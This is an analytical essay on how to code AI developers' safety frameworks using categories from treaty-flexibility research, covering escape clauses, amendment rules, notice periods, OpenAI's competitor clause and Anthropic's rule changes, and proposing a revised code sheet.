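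An index that counts clauses therefore ranks frameworks in the wrong order. The six-item index that Université Laval lists gives a treaty one point for each way out that its text provides. Suppose a developer publishes a single promise not to release any model that fails certain safety tests. This framework scores 0, so it looks more rigid than the average environmental agreement, which scores 0.878. If the developer then adds a clause restricting its own freedom to change the promise, and the coders treat a change as a withdrawal, the score rises even though the framework has become more rigid.

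| Framework | Index score | When the developer can first weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise alone | 0 | Today |
| With 60 days' notice of any change | 1 | In 60 days |
| With 60 days' notice, and no change in the first two years | 2 | In two years |

The clauses that raise the score make the framework harder to change. In a treaty, the points would be justified because the clauses would let a party leave when it otherwise could not. But the developer could already change its framework at any time, so the clauses only delay changes.

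Only some of the index's items change direction when the author can rewrite the text, so reversing the whole index would not fix this. An exception to the main promise, such as one for models that only government testers will use, loosens a framework just as it loosens a treaty. The items on notice and minimum validity reverse. A right to make reservations or to withdraw in part adds nothing, because the author can already do both. An end date could tighten a framework by prompting the developer to renew its promise, or loosen it by letting the promise lapse quietly. The index also leaves out amendment procedures, which matter more for a framework than all six items.

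If a framework doesn't mention waivers, a developer that ignores its own rule without changing the text has broken the rule, and under California's SB 53 it may face a penalty if the rule is in its statutory framework. If the framework doesn't mention amendment either, the developer can still rewrite the rule. Coders therefore need a separate entry for each kind of silence.

### Three questions for each category

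We can test whether a treaty category fits by asking who else must act before the author can relax an obligation, what the author must show, and whether it must wait, give notice or pay compensation. The table gives the answers for a framework with one author.

| Category | Who else must act | What the author must show | Time, notice or compensation | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | Nobody outside the company | That its own condition holds | Publicity, at most | Partial |
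| Notice period | Nobody | Nothing | The stated days, if any | Partial |
| Amendment procedure | Executives or a board, in place of other parties | Sometimes its reasons | Publication | Partial |
| Scheduled review | Nobody | That it held the review | A fixed interval | Partial |
| Reservation | Nobody, as no other party can object | Nothing | None | Poor |
| Renegotiation provision | Nobody, as there is no one to bargain with | Nothing | None | Poor |
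| Withdrawal clause | Nobody, as there is no membership to end | Nothing | None | Poor |

An escape clause in a framework can still have a trigger and conditions, and can still require the developer to justify itself, but there is no injured partner to compensate and usually no independent judge. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Risk Report that relies partly on the dangers other developers pose must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are fairly demanding, but Anthropic's own executives, Board and trust approve the justification.

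The treaty category for amendment procedures partly fits safety frameworks, because approval inside a company can constrain changes. The strength of that constraint depends on who appoints the approvers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The Board can reverse leadership's decision, so a coder should record the Board as a possible veto and the advisory group as consultation only.

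OpenAI also reviews its framework at least once a year. In a treaty, a party that likes the existing terms can often block changes at a scheduled review. No one has that power when a company reviews its own policy, so the schedule makes the company reconsider the text but doesn't protect people who rely on it.

The category of reservations mostly doesn't apply to a text its author can rewrite, but some provisions have a similar effect. Anthropic recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them on its own, which resembles a reservation to a treaty that nobody has yet concluded. In April 2025, OpenAI narrowed its framework by moving persuasion out of it and demoting nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. A state that did this to a treaty would be making a late reservation, which the other parties could block. True reservations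 are possible only where a developer joins a text that others also sign. In 2025, for example, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice.

When a developer can rewrite its own framework, renegotiation is reduced to consultation. Anthropic's Board must consult the trust before changing the policy, but the trust has nothing to trade and can't refuse. An end date would not force anyone to bargain either. When a treaty lapses, every party loses what the others had promised, so they all have a reason to negotiate. A developer whose framework lapses loses only a restriction on itself and whatever credibility the framework had earned.

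For a safety framework, withdrawal can only mean repealing the entire framework or leaving an outside arrangement such as the Seoul commitments. A developer that can remove the inconvenient parts one at a time rarely has reason to accept the bad publicity of a repeal. A dataset that recorded only repeals would therefore probably contain almost no cases and make frameworks look very durable.

### OpenAI's competitor clause on a code sheet

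OpenAI's clause on competitors is the part of its framework most like a treaty's escape clause. It applies to High capabilities, which significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and to Critical capabilities, which create a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. Two careful coders could fill in the sheet as follows.

| Question | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of clause | Escape clause | Standing permission to amend |
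| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The same |
| Who else must act | Nobody | The rival, whose conduct is the condition |
| Who judges the trigger | OpenAI | The same |
| What OpenAI must show | That the trigger is real, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | The same |
| Notice | None | Not stated |
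| Duration | Unlimited | As long as the rival's safeguards stay weaker |
| Compensation | None | The same |

They agree on four of the eight answers. This is a deliberately hard case, so the result doesn't predict how often coders would disagree about a whole framework. But each disagreement points to a definition missing from the glossary.

The coders' disagreement about duration also explains why they disagree about the kind of clause. An escape clause is temporary, but OpenAI doesn't commit to restoring its safeguards if the rival later improves. The first coder's reason is that the framework's text stays the same while OpenAI uses the clause. The second reasons that lowering a requirement with no end date amounts to amending it. The glossary could settle this by reserving "escape clause" for provisions that specify when the obligation returns. Under that rule, OpenAI's clause is a conditional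 permission to amend, and Article XIX of the GATT is still an escape clause because it allows relief only for as long as needed to address the injury.

OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, but its framework doesn't specify whether it must do so beforehand, so a coder could reasonably record notice as "none" or "not stated". The glossary should also distinguish outsiders who must consent from outsiders whose conduct triggers the clause, since a rival that releases a dangerous model has not agreed to anything.

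The choice of document to code can matter more than any of these definitions. Fortune (2025) quoted a shorter line in which OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Someone who coded only that line would miss the full clause's duty to confirm the trigger, its acknowledgement and its minimum level of safeguards. They would also miss that the clause covers a rival that has developed a system without releasing it.

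Even where the coders agree, their answers may suggest a stricter test than exists in practice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) divides the judgement behind such clauses into three steps. A developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. The developer may overestimate the rival's model by relying on the rival's press releases, and underestimate safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. If it is right 80% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, it is right about all three only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Williams and colleagues found that no company's framework explained how the company would carry out these steps. A coder should therefore record separately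 whether the text requires proof and whether it specifies a method.

### Anthropic's amendment rule on a code sheet

Bélanger and Morin's questions about adoption, entry into force and coverage are easy to answer for Anthropic's rule, but some of the answers mean very little.

| Question | Answer from the text | Where coders could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | – |
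| Who adopts it | The Board, in consultation with the trust | Whether consultation counts as outside involvement |
| When it takes effect | On a date that Anthropic chooses | – |
| Whom it binds | Anthropic | Whether the question applies at all |
| Notice | Publication on or before the effective date | Zero days or "not stated" |
| What Anthropic must explain | The differences from the previous text | Whether the reasons it usually adds count |
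| Limits on what it may change | None | – |

The four families of amendment procedure no longer differ when a text has only one party. Every party must consent to a change, which defines a Hard Veto, but a majority of one can also impose it, as in a Hard Majority. A coder who followed the treaty manual literally could place Anthropic in the family that gives dissenters the most protection, even though there are no other parties to dissent. The coder should instead leave the family blank and record who inside the company can refuse a change.

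The trust's role is harder to code. A coder who read only the amendment rule would record no outside veto, while one who also read the company's governance documents might record some indirect power through the directors the trust elects. COIL's rule of coding only the text favours recording no veto. That rule seems too narrow for companies, because a board's independence depends almost entirely on documents outside the framework.

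Developers also keep moving relevant material into other documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that sets out how its practices meet the legal requirements of California and the EU. In it, the company explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the law's thresholds for computing power. A coder who combined the two would describe a set of obligations that exists in neither. It is safer to code them separately and record which one a regulator can enforce.

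Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research shows why this matters for triggers too. Zinner points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the prospectus amendment, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the company based its announcement on the models it expected in the future. But under the policy, a model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. The announcement may therefore have put no existing model in that category, and a coder who recorded only "threshold met" could wrongly infer that the duty to obtain an external review applied.

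### When a developer changes a rule it has missed

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late and doubled the interval between evaluations. The treaty coding sheets described earlier have no single category for a missed deadline combined with a rule change. It was not an escape, because Anthropic invoked no clause before the deadline. A complete record would need to code both a breach, for the missed deadline, and an amendment, for the longer interval.

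A developer can disclose a breach of its safety framework and replace the rule it broke on the same day, so a coding sheet needs to link the two events. Treaty researchers have had less need to record that link because a state that breaks a treaty can't normally amend it alone.

| Question | Anthropic, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| What did the developer miss? | The three-month interval between evaluations |
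| By how much? | Three days |
| Who disclosed it? | Anthropic |
| What happened to the rule? | The interval became six months |
| Direction of the change | Looser |
| Size of the change compared with the miss | About 90 days against 3, or 30 times |
| Stated reason | Frequent deadlines displaced thorough testing |

The ratio of 30 marks a change worth examining more closely, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic acted in bad faith. A ratio near 1 would suggest a narrow repair.

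A developer can also amend a rule before missing it. In version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025, Anthropic recorded its decision to drop a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time 52 days later, at about the point when the old commitment would have become important. Anthropic's explanation, that dangerous capabilities don't naturally arrive in discrete levels, is a reasonable objection to the old rule. But a dataset of missed requirements would omit this change, and would make developers that amend early look more reliable than those that amend late. The sheet should therefore also record how soon after an amendment the old rule would have applied.

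Vaguer promises are harder to code as kept or missed. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and linked to the page that introduced the April 2025 version. If the new version came only after that, OpenAI's expectation was wrong. Whether it also missed a requirement depends on how the coder reads "we expect to". It is best to grade each promise as a commitment, an intention or a forecast before checking whether the developer kept it, so that the outcome doesn't influence the grade.

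### Promises that states make alone

A treaty may be the wrong comparison for a text with one author. States also make commitments on their own, and international law covers whether a state can take such a commitment back.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 its president and ministers announced publicly that the atmospheric tests would end. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the Court held that these statements bound France, although no other state had accepted them or given anything in return. It also held that France had not implicitly kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the matter. The Court declined because the earlier case, like France's promise, had concerned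 only atmospheric tests.

The International Law Commission summarised the law in its 2006 principles on unilateral declarations. A declaration binds a state only if the state makes it publicly, shows an intention to be bound and uses clear and specific terms. The state can't revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any revocation terms in the declaration, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

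Acceptances of the Court's jurisdiction are more formal. A state can declare that it accepts the Court's authority over disputes with other states that have done the same. The United States made such a declaration in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending it. On 6 April 1984 it announced that disputes with Central American states were excluded with immediate effect. Nicaragua filed its case three days later. Later that year, in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the Court ruled that the United States could change its declaration but had to respect its own notice period, so the case went ahead. Nicaragua's declaration had no notice clause. The Court suggested that, by analogy with treaties, a state should give reasonable notice before ending such a declaration.

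National climate pledges under the Paris Agreement look most like safety frameworks. Each government writes its own pledge, publishes it and submits a new one every five years. The agreement provides that each new pledge "will represent a progression", and that a government may adjust its pledge at any time to make it more ambitious. It has no penalty for a government that lowers its pledge.

| Text | If it doesn't mention change | Who can rule on a change |
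|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Presumably no withdrawal | Other parties, and sometimes a court |
| Binding declaration | No arbitrary revocation | A court, if it has jurisdiction |
| Acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction | Probably reasonable notice | The Court |
| Climate pledge | The Paris Agreement's rules apply | Nobody with power to reject it |
| Safety framework | The developer may change it | Nobody, unless a statute applies |

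A text's sole author is not always free to change it. France wrote its declaration alone and still could not revoke it at will. That freedom depends on the governing law, and no doctrine like the one in the *Nuclear Tests* cases generally turns a company's published policy into a binding promise. The Commission's principles apply only to states. Many sentences in frameworks would also fail its test of clear and specific terms, since developers often write that they "strive" or "expect" to do something.

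These texts still fit frameworks better than treaties do, because their categories don't require a second signatory. Following the principles, a coder could record reliance, meaning who has acted on the promise and could be hurt if the developer drops it. Legislators who built statutes around the frameworks are one example. Employees who joined a company because of its policy may be another, although a coder would need evidence that this was why they joined.

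The *Nicaragua* ruling shows that a notice period can constrain a single author, and that its value depends on what others can do before it ends. Nicaragua could file a case in that time. If a developer announced a weaker rule sixty days in advance, employees could object and customers could leave, but only a regulator with the right powers could stop the change. A coder should record both the length of the notice period and what outsiders can do during it.

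Climate pledges add a category that treaty coding sheets lack, the permitted direction of change. That direction can be hard to judge. In 2020 Brazil kept its target of a 43% cut from 2005 levels by 2030 but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions, so the emissions permitted in 2030 rose from about 1.2 to about 1.6 billion tonnes. Anthropic's revisions of its research threshold raise a similar problem, because a developer can weaken a commitment by changing how it measures the trigger, even if the promised safeguards stay the same. Coders therefore have to compare what the old and new rules would require in the same situation.

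### A revised code sheet

The sheet below draws on the treaty projects and the unilateral texts, but it is a new proposal that no existing dataset uses. Each entry describes one change to a framework or one clause that permits a change, so a policy revised eight times has at least eight entries.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Which text is it? | Document, version and date, and whether a regulator can enforce it |
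| What does silence permit? | Amendment, waiver, both or neither, under the law that applies |
| Who must agree? | Executives, board, outside body or regulator, each marked as consulted or able to refuse |
| What starts it? | Nothing, a date, a test result or a rival's conduct, and who decides that it has happened |
| What must the developer show, and to whom? | Nothing, the changed text, reasons or evidence |
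| How long before a weaker rule applies? | Days of public notice, with "not stated" separate from zero |
| When does the old rule return? | On a date, when a condition ends, or never |
| Which way does the change go? | Tighter, looser, mixed or unclear, judged on the same facts |
| Was the old rule missed or about to apply? | Missed by how much, or days until it would have applied |

The answers should stay separate rather than be combined into a single score, because a developer that must give sixty days' notice but needs nobody's consent is hard to rank against one that needs an outside body's consent but can act without notice. A study that needs numbers can enter the days of notice and the presence of an outside veto into a regression as separate variables.

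This sheet correctly orders the three hypothetical frameworks introduced at the start, because it records the wait itself instead of giving a point for mentioning one. It would settle the argument over duration in OpenAI's competitor clause with the answer "never", because OpenAI doesn't commit to restoring the old level. Coders will probably disagree most on the question about direction. In its record of changes, Anthropic describes version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledges some substantive changes to the research threshold, and two coders could easily differ on whether those made the threshold easier to reach.

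The small number of developers is a more basic limit. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025. Coding every version of each framework would add entries without adding developers, and the results could mostly describe whichever developer revises most often.

### Does mutual insurance still explain the clauses?

Most explanations of treaty flexibility depend on states insuring one another against bad outcomes. Helfer notes that clauses a state can use alone usually reduce uncertainty only for that state, while clauses used collectively reduce it for everyone. A developer that writes its own safety framework has no one to share the risk with. It also has no partner whose cooperation it could keep by accepting a penalty, as governments do in Rosendorff and Milner's model.

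A state needs a flexibility clause because it would otherwise be bound by the treaty's existing terms. A developer can revise its framework without one, so uncertainty explains why Anthropic changes its policy but not why it wrote an amendment rule. That rule slightly restricts Anthropic by requiring the Board's approval and publication. Framework clauses about change therefore need the opposite explanation from treaty clauses. We should expect more of them where a developer wants outsiders to believe its promises, rather than where it most fears being bound by them.

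The best reply is that developers' promises increasingly refer to one another. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with competitors'. Anthropic hopes that its conditional commitments will help avoid a race to the bottom, to the extent that other developers also invest in safety and demonstrate that they do. If several developers adopted such commitments, the result would resemble an unsigned treaty, because each would have a reason to be careful so that the others stayed careful too.

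The existing clauses make developers depend on one another but give them little insurance. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 2. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the three could lower its safeguards to 3 if it judged that total risk would not meaningfully rise. Under commitments like Anthropic's, the three could keep their safeguards at 8, but they would no longer have a duty to match careful competitors, because not all competitors would be careful. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a partner tolerates one government's escape and cooperation resumes, whereas here one developer's weak safeguards can release all the others from a commitment. Williams and colleagues warn of this kind of sudden erosion.

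These conditional promises are also easy to remove. Google DeepMind dropped its general statement about depending on others' adoption in September 2025, seven months after introducing it. It kept a narrower provision that lets it adjust security levels when a model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. A state relying on a treaty partner's conditional promise would have a say in changing it.

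Statutes provide a stronger reply because they add a second party with its own powers. The penalties under SB 53 give a developer a reason to want lawful ways out. If fear of penalties drives flexibility, developers should write looser terms in the documents they use for legal compliance than in their own safety policies. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law, and Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is the weaker of its two. Both are consistent with this prediction, but the first is the company's own account and the second is a critic's. A fair test would code both documents from every developer that has two.

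The commitment problem is the treaty idea that carries over best. It can arise with only one party, if that party's incentives change after it makes a promise, as when a developer promises to pause and then finds itself close to a profitable release. Treaties that face this problem tend to have longer waiting periods. A developer could adopt a waiting period that delayed only changes that weaken its policy, so that it could still tighten the policy at any time. Neither Anthropic's amendment rule nor OpenAI's has a waiting period.
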